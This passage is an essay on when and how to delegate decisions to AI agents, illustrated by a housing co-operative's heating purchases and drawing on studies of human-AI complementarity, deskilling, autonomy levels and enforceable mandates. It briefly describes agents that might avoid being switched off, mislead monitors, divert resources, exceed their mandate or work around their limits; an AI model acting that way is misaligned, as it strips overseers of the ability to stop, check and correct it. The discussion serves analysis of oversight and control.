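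Chai and Railton acknowledge that this freedom is also dangerous, because an agent that forms its own intermediate goals might plan to avoid being switched off, to mislead the people monitoring it or to divert resources to itself. They add that people are much worse at understanding AI agents and predicting their behaviour than they are with other humans, whom evolution has equipped with social emotions.

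Chai and Railton argue against keeping agents under the closest possible control. They think an agent, like a growing child, needs some judgement of its own to be safe, because its users may be mistaken or malicious. They want developers to align AI agents with core ethical principles and with principles for forming beliefs, so that an agent does not simply do what whoever controls it wants. This is hard to reconcile with the economic model, which counts any departure from the principal's preferences as bias. If the manager wanted to hide a defect in the boiler from a supplier, the model would count an honest agent as biased, but Chai and Railton would want the agent to be honest.

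### People, systems and the two together

Whether AI systems judge better than people is partly an empirical question, and researchers have also tested whether the two do better together. For a time, the standard summary was *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), it covered 106 experiments with 370 measured effects. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining the two brought a gain of 0.46 when the people were stronger, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

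Raz's reasoning would predict the last of these results, because someone who weighs her own opinion against that of a better judge pulls the answer towards her own mistakes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial, also from 2024, in which doctors showed a similar pattern. Fifty physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access to a better judge is evidently not enough if people do not know when to defer to it.

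*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of judgements with a newer system. The researchers assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing collections, covering factual knowledge, reasoning about long documents and spotting deception. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most frequent answer. More than 420 people recruited online also answered, three to five per question. Both the people and the model rated their own confidence. The researchers dropped one collection because the model got nearly all of it right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set rules for choosing between the human and machine answers, and tested the rules on the other 952.

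On those 952 questions, the majority answer of the human participants was right 49.9% of the time and the model was right 68.9% of the time. Choosing between them by confidence raised accuracy to 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a rule that always chose correctly could have reached about 78%. The confidence rule fell far short of this because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

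Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, against 37.7% for the model alone, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. People improved by 17.4 points where one of the model's suggestions was correct, but by only 5.3 where the model was wrong, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. They had learned to use correct suggestions but showed little sign of catching wrong ones. The researchers also tried breaking questions into parts and giving people those on which the model was unsure. This helped on long documents and factual searches but made no difference on deception, probably because the separate parts no longer showed whether anyone was being deceptive.

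The 19-point gap is between members of the public and GPT-5-mini, so it does not show how the best people compare with the best system. Some of the questions were graduate-level science, and GPT-5-mini was far from the strongest model available by the time the results appeared. In one of the deception collections, the human majority was slightly ahead, at 83.3% to 81.7%, though on only 60 questions.

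*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports the same obstacle. It compares people, two AI models and several ways of combining them on 3,163 test items. On one set of 717 items, people working alone were right 46.1% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 53.4%. The best combination only equalled Sonnet. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or Sonnet had it would have raised the score to 70.4%. People evidently know a good deal that the system does not, but a manager cannot use that knowledge without being able to tell when to overrule the system.

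More encouragingly, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that combining human and AI judgements could beat the AI alone at judging factual accuracy, although a majority of the human raters was less accurate than the AI. Giving raters a search tool together with the evidence it had found was the only kind of help that significantly improved their own accuracy. The search tool by itself made no difference. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours collecting the human and machine judgements independently and combining them afterwards, so that people form a view before the AI influences it. The board could easily try this by having each member rank the last three offers before opening the agent's ranking.

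A supporter of the view can fairly use these results to argue for leaving a decision to the system when it is clearly more accurate and nobody can tell in advance which of its answers are wrong. But nearly all the studies used questions with known answers. No such answer exists for how much the members value a lower price compared with a shorter contract, because that depends on what they want.

### When nobody knows the bias

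Holmström's principal knows the agent's bias, b, but the manager has no such figure for his AI agent, and a wrong guess can increase losses. Suppose the members believe the bias is 0.2 and set the cap at 0.8, but the bias is really 0.4. Their average loss is then 0.088, slightly more than if they had bought half the gas without asking anyone. The cap still helps, because without it their average loss would be 0.160.

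Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, considers a principal who does not know her proxy's preferences but could offer different terms to proxies of different kinds. If she dislikes large errors strongly enough, she does best by offering them all the same cap. The co-operative would then not need to find out which kind of agent it had before setting a limit, though it would still need some idea of how likely each kind was.

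The members may not even know whether the agent prefers too much or too little. Voters face this problem when they write a constitution before knowing what future politicians will want, and Laussel and Long (2019) show that it is best to impose both a floor and a cap. In the gas example, suppose the agent might prefer 0.2 too much or 0.2 too little. If the members allow any share between 0.2 and 0.8, they lose 0.029 either way. With only the cap, they would lose 0.040 whenever the agent preferred too little. The floor makes no difference when the agent prefers too much, because it then never wants to buy less than 0.2. Laussel and Long also find that the permitted range should be wider when the state of the world is more uncertain.

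The bias may also vary by situation. An agent might choose sensibly among ordinary offers but give in to a supplier who writes that the price will double at midnight. Suppose it has no bias nine times out of ten and a bias of 0.6 the tenth time, for an average of 0.06. Under full delegation, a constant bias of 0.06 would give the members a loss of 0.0036. The variable bias gives them an average loss of 0.036, ten times as much, because the loss grows with the square of the bias. A test that measured only the average bias would therefore miss most of the risk.

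If the bias changes sharply with θ, it may be best to offer the proxy just two options, according to 1991 work by Melumad and Shibano that Ball and Gao cite. For instance, the members could let the agent choose only between fixing a quarter of the gas and fixing three quarters. All these models assume that the proxy cannot exceed its mandate, an assumption that has to be tested for AI agents.

### Right on average, wrong today

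Raz's account has a related difficulty. He held in 2006 that an authority must be knowable, meaning that the people it directs can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises the account because people may be unable to tell whether the authority judges better. Members who cannot read a tariff table are in this position.

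Raz could drop the requirement, but Kirby argues that following an authority is consistent with relying on one's own judgement only if one judges the authority to be legitimate. Yet some of what Raz says about government seems to allow a state to bind citizens who are mistaken about what is good for them. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose between these two positions. Without the requirement, an AI system could have authority over people who had no idea whether it was any good.

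Opacity alone does not necessarily make an AI system unknowable. Chai and Railton point out that nobody can see fully into another person's mind, or even their own, and that researchers can probe artificial networks in ways they cannot probe people. People also trust a surgeon because of her record, without following her reasoning. The members could check whether the agent has a similar record.

A record covers a class of cases, but the members have to decide a single case. GPT-5-mini was right on 86.7% of the factual search questions that Xu and colleagues set and on 19.3% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems. Its overall score of 68.9% is a poor guide to its accuracy on either set. Doctors have long faced the same problem, because a treatment that works for most patients may harm the one they are treating.

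A defender of the view can reasonably reply that nobody can follow an authority only when it is right, since anyone who could tell when it was right would not need it. If the agent does better than the members over 100 decisions, and the members cannot tell which of its decisions are bad, they should accept all 100. This argument works for daily radiator settings, where good days make up for bad ones, but not for a three-year contract, because the co-operative signs too few of them for good ones to make up for a bad one.

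It also matters whether the members know something relevant that the record leaves out. If half the flats are about to be empty for renovation, an agent that has only last year's bills will buy too much gas for next winter, however accurate it has been elsewhere. A neighbour who knows about the renovation has good grounds for overruling the agent, even if she is usually the worse judge.

The members could run a trial before handing over the decision. For two winters the agent would record its choices without acting on them while the board kept deciding, and in spring the members would compare both sets of choices with actual prices and consumption. This would give them a rough estimate of the agent's bias and errors for their own building. But two winters are a small sample, and if both were mild, the members would learn little about how the agent would choose in a shortage.

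## The view that some decisions should stay with people

The members may have reasons to keep some choices for themselves even if the AI agent would choose better. Raz's independence condition allows for this, since it exempts decisions that are more important to make oneself than to get right. People who want to reserve decisions for humans also have three reasons that Raz did not discuss. Some acts are worth less when someone else performs them. People who stop making a kind of decision may lose the skill they need to supervise whoever makes it. A system that nobody can stop might do more harm than any convenience could justify. These arguments cover different decisions, so if one fails, the others may still hold.

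### Apologies, promises, partners and votes

Suppose the manager has shouted at a tenant over an unpaid bill, and asks an AI agent to apologise for him. The agent sends her a graceful message, which he never reads. She cannot tell from it whether he regrets shouting, because he has not had to think about what he did. An apology is valuable in large part because the person making it has to see what he did wrong and admit it to the person he wronged.

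This is compatible with Ludwig's account, in which a spokesperson's words can count as a group's announcement. A company can apologise through a spokesperson because people at the company have decided that it was wrong, and she delivers their decision. The manager could likewise dictate his apology to an agent that corrects his spelling, but he cannot delegate the regret or the decision to express it. Promises work in much the same way. If an agent tells a friend in hospital that the manager will visit on Sunday, and the manager only finds out on Saturday night, he may well be obliged to go. But the friend mistakenly believed that he had decided to come.

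An automated system could search for a partner for someone, as matchmakers do, and arrange the first meeting. But people generally want their partners to have chosen them, and someone who marries because of a compatibility score has left much of that choice to the system, though the couple may still be happy.

A member of the co-operative who is away can have a neighbour cast her vote, because she has already decided how to vote. If an AI agent decides for her, the ballot still counts but does not reflect her judgement. Votes also become less independent when many people use the same system. Suppose a question has a right answer, and three members each have a 70% chance of finding it, independently of one another. A majority of them will be right 78.4% of the time. If all three copy one system that is right 70% of the time, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. A system that was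 right 90% of the time would do better than the three independent members, so this second objection does not apply if the system is accurate enough. Members would still have a reason to decide for themselves how warm to keep the stairwell, because that question has no right answer and they vote on it to have a say.

Acting in person may also keep people honest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment in which 205 participants reported the results of ten die rolls themselves, while another 596 could do the same or delegate the report to a machine. Those who delegated instructed the machine by writing rules, choosing its training data, or setting its goal as accuracy or profit, depending on their group. Someone who chooses profit never has to state a false number herself. The experiment concerns temptation in a game, so it does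 not show the value of an apology or a vote, but it gives the members a reason to want the manager to report the meter readings himself.

Ideas about what people must do in person also change. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) describe systems that might ask patients about their preferences or obtain their consent to treatment. They point out that mechanical ventilation and organ transplantation have already changed how people understand life and death. Patients may one day be as comfortable discussing consent with software as they are with a printed form. But Ranisch and Salloch's framework describes how technology changes values, not whether the new values are better, so later acceptance would not prove that nothing had been lost. In this example, too, the software takes over only the doctor's part,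 and the patient still gives consent.

### Losing the skill to supervise

The manager can spot a bad clause in a heating contract because he has negotiated a dozen of them. If the agent negotiates them for the next five years, he will be out of practice and his successor may never have negotiated one. Bandura made a similar point about human proxies. The loss is hard to notice while the contracts stay good, because nobody tests the manager. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, calls this kind of arrangement background delegation. The user remains formally responsible for the results while taking less and less part in producing them.

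If this is right, delegation erodes people's ability to check the work, which safe delegation requires. The manager may have a good reason to delegate at first, because he can check the agent's work, but lose that reason a few years later as his ability to check declines, even though the agent has not changed.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) examined four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. A wider trial switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The study compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done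 more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one precancerous growth or cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study cannot show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of doctors without AI. The mix of patients also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But in the appraisal *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks it likely that other differences between the patients affected the result. Zhou adds that the researchers had no record of how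 long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths.

Doctors using AI during colonoscopies found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have made AI look better than it was by comparing it with unassisted work that exposure to AI had weakened. The lower rate could also mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

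Even if AI did cause the fall, three months of data cannot show whether doctors lost skill or just paid less attention. A doctor who will have AI help again tomorrow may look less carefully without it today, but recover once it is gone for good. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested this at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

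| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. They also seemed to do better afterwards, but that gain almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The study therefore showed no lasting harm or lasting learning.

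They cannot rule out a small loss. Their estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, though not with the 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma that Budzyń and colleagues estimated. The less experienced doctors had also been in the study for almost two years on average by the last phase, and might have improved more without AI. Three of them did no more than 25 colonoscopies in that phase. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) even reported better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors. Together, these results fit a temporary loss of attention at least as well as a lasting loss of skill.

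Spotting polyps is also a narrower task than judging a contract, and the evidence on broader judgement is more limited. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. The physicians missed errors while using the model, but the trial does not show that using it had made them worse at catching errors. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people by Gerlich, in which frequent users of AI tools tended to offload more of their thinking and do worse on critical thinking. The survey cannot show which came first, since people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. The heavy chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed worried about their own decline, but nobody tested their skills. None of these studies followed people who had delegated a task to an AI agent for years and then had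 to take it back, as the members might.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Psychologists have also studied the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. They can measure it indirectly because people underestimate the time between their own deliberate action and its result.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured people's sense of control in a flight simulator. Thirteen staff of the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert in flying, had to steer a simulated aircraft away from others in its path. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out. At higher levels, the computer took over first the choice, then the entry as well, and finally the button. After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay before a message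 reported whether it had worked. The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed and the less participants rated themselves as a cause of the manoeuvre.

The experiment was small, with nine manoeuvres at each level, and did not test whether people with a weaker sense of agency fly worse. At the highest level, participants had no button to press, so they timed the delay from a light and a sound instead. The lower ratings were also accurate, since participants were doing less. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a review of such research, describes a similar drop in people who order another person to act, so machines are not the only cause.

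The feeling of control can also be mistaken. Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, had people press a key to stop a moving circle, after telling them that in most trials it would stop by itself. People felt more in control of stopping the circle if it flashed when they pressed the key, although the flash had no effect on whether it stopped. Similarly, the company that supplies the co-operative's agent could make the manager feel in charge by adding buttons that respond when pressed but don't affect what the agent does.

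More recent work concerns decisions, which are closer to what the members delegate. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) randomly assigned 300 people to read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their average sense of control was 5.07, 3.94 and 3.32 on a scale from 1 to 7. But the scenarios specified how much authority the human kept, so participants may largely have repeated what they had read. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* (2026) predicts that AI suggestions will reduce people's sense of agency over their decisions but leave their sense of agency over the outcomes unchanged. If this untested prediction is correct, a manager could feel fully in charge of the heating while the agent makes most of the choices. The board would learn more by asking him to assess a contract unaided than by asking him how much in control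 he feels.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that fully autonomous agents are too dangerous to build. They define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code beyond predefined constraints, and distinguish five levels of agent by how much of a program the AI model controls.

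| Level | What the model controls | Example in the co-operative |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises an offer |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | It sorts emails from suppliers into urgent and routine |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | It looks up the prices it needs |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It bargains until it has a good offer |
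| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, and it writes and runs new code | It programs its own way into systems for which nobody gave it a tool |

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and the news, and sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They then asked how greater autonomy affects each value. A more autonomous system can save its user more work, but it also poses greater risks to privacy, safety and security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a breach they had not foreseen. Steps that look safe individually may also add up to something harmful, and people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right.

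Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. Those computers were very different from AI agents, but the case shows why someone should be able to check a machine's conclusion before anyone acts on it.

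This qualitative analysis gives reasons to expect more risk with more autonomy, but it does not estimate the likelihood or size of the harms, so it cannot show by itself that no benefit would outweigh them. The argument is stronger when comparing two systems that can do the same work, only one of which people can stop. The system they cannot stop offers hardly any extra benefit, and using it takes away their remedy for every mistake they failed to foresee.

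There are exceptions, such as when a system has to act faster than anyone could intervene, or where nobody can reach it. The people in control may also be malicious, which is partly why Chai and Railton want agents to have some judgement of their own. But an agent can refuse to help with a fraud without being able to stop people from switching it off. Mitchell and colleagues discuss a further objection, that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. This is reasonable, since a system can help with these problems, for example by forecasting floods, while people remain able to stop it.

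Their table and text define full autonomy differently. The table includes any model that creates and runs new code, while the text adds that the code must go beyond predefined constraints. Many coding assistants write and run programs inside a closed environment set up by their developers, so they are fully autonomous by the table's definition but not by the text's. The case against full autonomy is much more convincing under the text's narrower definition.

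Taking a human out of a decision does not make a system fully autonomous. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without anyone checking its results, but it can only report what it finds. In a trial with 900 people, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

Limits that depend on companies' caution can also change quickly. Mitchell and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Mateescu describes Microsoft's Copilot Actions, which lets users ask an AI system to buy tickets and book travel in the background.

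### Choosing what to delegate, and taking it back

In 2018, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed a more flexible principle, which they called "decide-to-delegate". People keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves, and may hand over others when they have a strong enough reason, such as better results. They must also be able to take any decision back. Their example is a pilot who can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane herself. A law that reserves particular decisions for humans settles the matter in advance for everyone, whereas decide-to-delegate would let the members choose which decisions to keep. They could leave the choice of supplier to the agent this year and take it back next year.

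But a pilot can take over only if she can still fly. Similarly, a board cannot use its right to dismiss its agent if it has nobody who could negotiate without it. Mateescu sets five conditions for legitimate delegation, which together do much to make such a right usable.

| Condition | What users need | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | To decide what to delegate, and to be able to withdraw it | The agent's authority comes from default settings or blanket consent |
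| Bounded scope | Clear limits, such as a cap on spending | The agent gradually does more than users understood or agreed to |
| Intelligible oversight | To be able to work out what the agent did and why | Chains of delegated steps become too complicated to follow |
| Contestability | To be able to interrupt, revise or reverse what it does | Nobody can undo an action once the agent has taken it |
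| Preservation of practical capacities | Continued chances to supervise, understand and judge | Users take less and less part in the activity |

The first four conditions resemble limits that the members would already want if they saw the agent as their representative or as part of their group's procedure. The fifth condition, on practical capacities, adds the effect of delegation over time. An arrangement could satisfy the other four at first but become illegitimate years later because its users can no longer judge what the agent does. Mateescu thinks Copilot Actions illustrates authorisation, since users start each task themselves, but treats the long-term effects of relying on it as an open question.

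Mateescu derives the conditions from earlier writing on delegation and automation, but does not test them or say how much capacity is enough. Mateescu suggests preserving this capacity through measures such as periodic reviews and asking users to confirm actions. Users who confirm actions without reading them will not stay in practice, however. The manager would probably benefit more from negotiating one small contract a year himself and comparing the result with what the agent would have agreed.

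### Lapsed skills, freed time and borrowed abilities

People have let skills lapse for as long as they have had tools and specialists. Few drivers can shoe a horse, and hardly anyone works out square roots by hand. This has mostly been safe because other people kept the skill or the tool was easy to check without it. Someone who suspects a calculator is faulty can try another one. The argument from skill loss therefore fails if it requires people to remain able to do everything they delegate. The members, for example, bought a boiler though they have never been able to build one.

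The argument is much stronger for the skills needed to check a system or take over from it, if nobody independent has them. If every co-operative in the city uses the same agent and every manager has stopped negotiating, the board has nobody to ask for a second opinion. This holds even if the fall in the Polish study turns out to have another cause, because a new manager who has never negotiated a contract hasn't developed the skill at all.

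Delegation also frees effort for things that matter more, and insisting on human practice can harm the people the work is for. In a Swedish breast screening trial that Sánchez describes, radiologists read images from nearly 106,000 women, either with AI support or in the standard way. With AI, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and had 44% less reading to do. A hospital that refused this help to keep its radiologists in practice would miss cancers it could have found. The trial's results on cancers and workload don't show whether the radiologists could still read as well unaided. A hospital that uses AI could find out by having its radiologists read a sample of images before seeing the AI's assessment.

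Disabled people have particular reason to object to any general rule that people should do things for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues mention an agent that could help a blind person to navigate busy staircases. She could go where she liked without waiting for a guide, so relying on a proxy would increase her personal autonomy. Similarly, if a man who has lost his speech after a stroke chooses from several apologies drafted by an agent, he has apologised if he picks the one he means. Both cases are consistent with the claim that some acts must come from the person concerned, provided that the claim is about who makes the decision and means the words. The claim then covers rather few acts, and almost nothing that the co-operative would ask an agent to do about its heating.

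These cases also affect how to read the condition about practical capacities. Someone who has never been able to see the stairs can't preserve that capacity, and it would be unreasonable to call her use of the agent illegitimate for that reason. It makes more sense to require that someone she trusts can check the agent and that she has another way to get home if it fails.

None of these replies supports having a system that nobody can stop. Neither the blind traveller nor the radiologists benefit from being unable to switch a system off. The argument against full autonomy therefore survives, but it supports only keeping the means to intervene, and leaves open how much to delegate to systems that people can still stop. It also assumes that people will be able to intervene when they need to, even if an agent has found a way around its limits.

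## Whether systems keep to their mandate and people can check them

People can stop a system only if they notice that it is doing something it should not. If the co-operative's AI agent promises a supplier a five-year contract in an email that nobody reads, the off-switch will not help the members. All five views depend on whether agents stay within their limits and whether people can tell when they do not. On the instrument view, a deployer must foresee the range of things a system might do, which is hard if the system does not respect its limits. On the representative view, a mandate protects the members only if the agent keeps to it or suppliers can see that it has not. A group cannot contest a decision that nobody in it has noticed. The economic case for a cap assumes that the agent never exceeds it. With the bias of 0.4 in the gas example, the members would do better to decide alone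 if the agent ignored its cap more than about one time in ten. People who want to keep some decisions for themselves need the agent to leave those decisions to them.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about facts. Someone who thinks agents reliably keep to their limits could accept a broad mandate under almost any of these views, while someone who doubts it has reason to be careful under all of them.

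### Ways to describe an agent's discretion

*Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, 1998) distinguishes closed delegation, in which the principal specifies what to do, from open delegation, in which she specifies a result and leaves the plan to someone else. An agent told to "get us a heating contract" therefore has far more to decide than one told to "renew with the present supplier at last year's price".

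Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguished three ways of getting another party to act. In weak delegation, a person relies on something that will happen anyway, like a tenant who leaves her radiator off because the man downstairs always heats his flat. In mild delegation, she prompts him to act without asking, perhaps by remarking that pipes freeze in January. In strong delegation, she makes a request and he accepts it. They also noted that a helper can do more than anyone asked. An agent has "over-helped" if it is supposed to compare tariffs and also gives notice to the current supplier.

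Engineers have mostly preferred a single scale. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), this tradition began with Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely controlling undersea equipment. At the lowest level a person does everything, and at the highest the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. Near the middle, the computer acts if a person approves, and one level higher it acts unless a person objects in time. If the manager is on holiday, the contract stays unsigned at the lower of these two levels but goes through at the higher one. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that Parasuraman and colleagues later extended the scale to four separate functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing and acting. An agent could therefore rank high for comparing offers and low for signing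 them.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe five levels by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | The user's role | How it might work in the co-operative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The manager plans the search, and the agent summarises an offer when he asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the suppliers between them, and he can take over the agent's share at any time |
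| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and bargains, and asks him what he prefers; he can comment or pause it |
| 4 | Approver | The agent settles the supplier and the terms, and asks him to confirm the signature |
| 5 | Observer | The agent signs; he can read its log and switch it off |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that its ability does not determine it. A very capable agent can work at level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions. Feng and colleagues also think levels 4 and 5 carry similar risks if a level 4 agent needs only one click of approval to take a risky action.

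Authority is separate from any of these levels. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, define authority as which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy as how independently it makes them. They study supply chains, where Pactum AI already automates many of Walmart's negotiations with suppliers, so the co-operative's plan is not unusual. They tested their measure of autonomy in a simulation of the beer game, a business-school exercise in which a chain of firms order stock from one another. Autonomy was only weakly connected with costs. More of it helped the firms furthest from the customer and hurt those nearest, so a more independent agent may not save the members money.

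### Which tasks people can check and undo

A level describes the agent, but how much freedom the agent should have also depends on the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, lists eleven features of tasks that bear on delegation, including how much harm a failure would do, how uncertain the circumstances are and how far success is a matter of taste. The two that matter most for the co-operative are verifiability, which is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result, and reversibility, which is how far someone can undo the effects.

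| Task | Can the board check it? | Can the board undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare offers | Yes, by reading a sample of them | Yes, because nothing has happened yet |
| Adjust the radiators | Yes, with a thermometer | Usually, by the next day |
| Write to a supplier | Yes, if somebody reads the email | No, once the supplier has read it |
| Sign a contract | The price and length easily, but hardly whether a better deal was available | Only by paying a penalty |

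The two features depend on each other. A mistake that people can undo is harmless only if they find it in time. If the agent turns off the heating in an empty flat in January, anyone can turn it on again, but the pipes may burst before anyone looks.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a principal should delegate a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely, and should otherwise split the task until each part can be verified that way. The board could replace "find the best supplier" with three smaller tasks: collect at least five written offers, calculate what each would have cost at last year's consumption, and rank them by that cost. It could check all three with a calculator. The members would decide the remaining question of whether to pay more for a shorter contract.

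Splitting a small job may take longer than doing it oneself, because someone has to write and check the parts. Splitting also does not always help people find errors. When Xu and colleagues broke questions into parts for human reviewers, it made no difference to how well the reviewers spotted deception. A supplier's offer could pass every separate check and still be misleading as a whole.

### A mandate that computers can enforce

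Another computer can refuse what an agent has no authority to do only if someone has written the agent's mandate as data. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this using credentials, which are digital documents with a signature that exposes any later alteration. An agent presents its credential to whoever it deals with, and that party's computer checks it. The authorisation links the agent's actions to a particular human and expires at a fixed time. An agent exceeds its authority if it uses a permission it does not have, spends more than its budget or continues after the authorisation expires.

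The co-operative's mandate might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Principal | The co-operative, acting through its manager |
| Agent | The identifier of one particular agent |
| Permitted action | Sign contracts for heat |
| Amount | At most 60,000 euros a year in total |
| Length | At most three years |
| Valid | 1 to 30 September |
| Further delegation | None |
| Who can revoke it | The manager or the board |

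A supplier's computer could check the agent's signature without anyone having to judge what the agent intended. It would accept a signature for 58,000 euros on 29 September, but refuse one for 75,000 euros on the same day or one for 58,000 euros on 1 October.

The words "in total" matter because, if the limit applied to each contract separately, the agent could sign two contracts for 40,000 euros each and stay within it. Software is also easy to copy, so two copies of the agent with the same credential could each sign for 58,000 euros with a different supplier, and neither supplier would see anything wrong. To prevent this, the suppliers would have to check a shared record of what the agent had already committed.

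Ramil and colleagues also want the agent's identity to cover the model inside it, so that nobody can secretly swap the model. They offer proofs that, under stated assumptions, their scheme detects tampering and impersonation and enforces time limits. But the proofs cannot show that the manager chose sensible limits. Neither a credential nor a payment cap at the bank restricts what the agent promises by email.

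### Fifty hand-overs

The agent might pass the tariff research to another agent, which passes the calculations to a third. Suppose that each hand-over keeps to the mandate with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A chain of n hand-overs then keeps to it with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.82 for ten hand-overs and 0.36 for fifty. The probability falls below one half at the thirty-fifth hand-over. For a chain of fifty to have a 95% chance of keeping to the mandate, each hand-over would need a probability of about 0.999.

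Checks along the way make a big difference. If a check after every hand-over catches and corrects nine in ten departures from the mandate, the chance of an uncorrected departure falls from 2% to 0.2% per hand-over, and the chance of having none across fifty hand-overs is about 90%.

Real hand-overs are unlikely to be independent. Agents that share a model may share its mistakes, in which case a given chain is more likely to stay intact than the calculation suggests. If their mistakes coincided completely, a chain of fifty would have a 0.98 chance of staying intact. But when one chain failed, every other chain facing the same situation would probably fail too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a lack of variety among agents can lead to failures that spread in this way.

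Agents further down the chain may also be more likely to depart from the mandate, because each knows less about what the manager wanted. He might ask for a supplier that treats people in arrears decently. The next agent looks for one with satisfied customers, and the one after that for the highest rating. Each request is a fair paraphrase of the one before, but the last no longer includes the manager's condition. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. They want agents to query an ambiguous request even when it looks harmless, because otherwise small misreadings pass quickly down the chain.

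### How closely people watch

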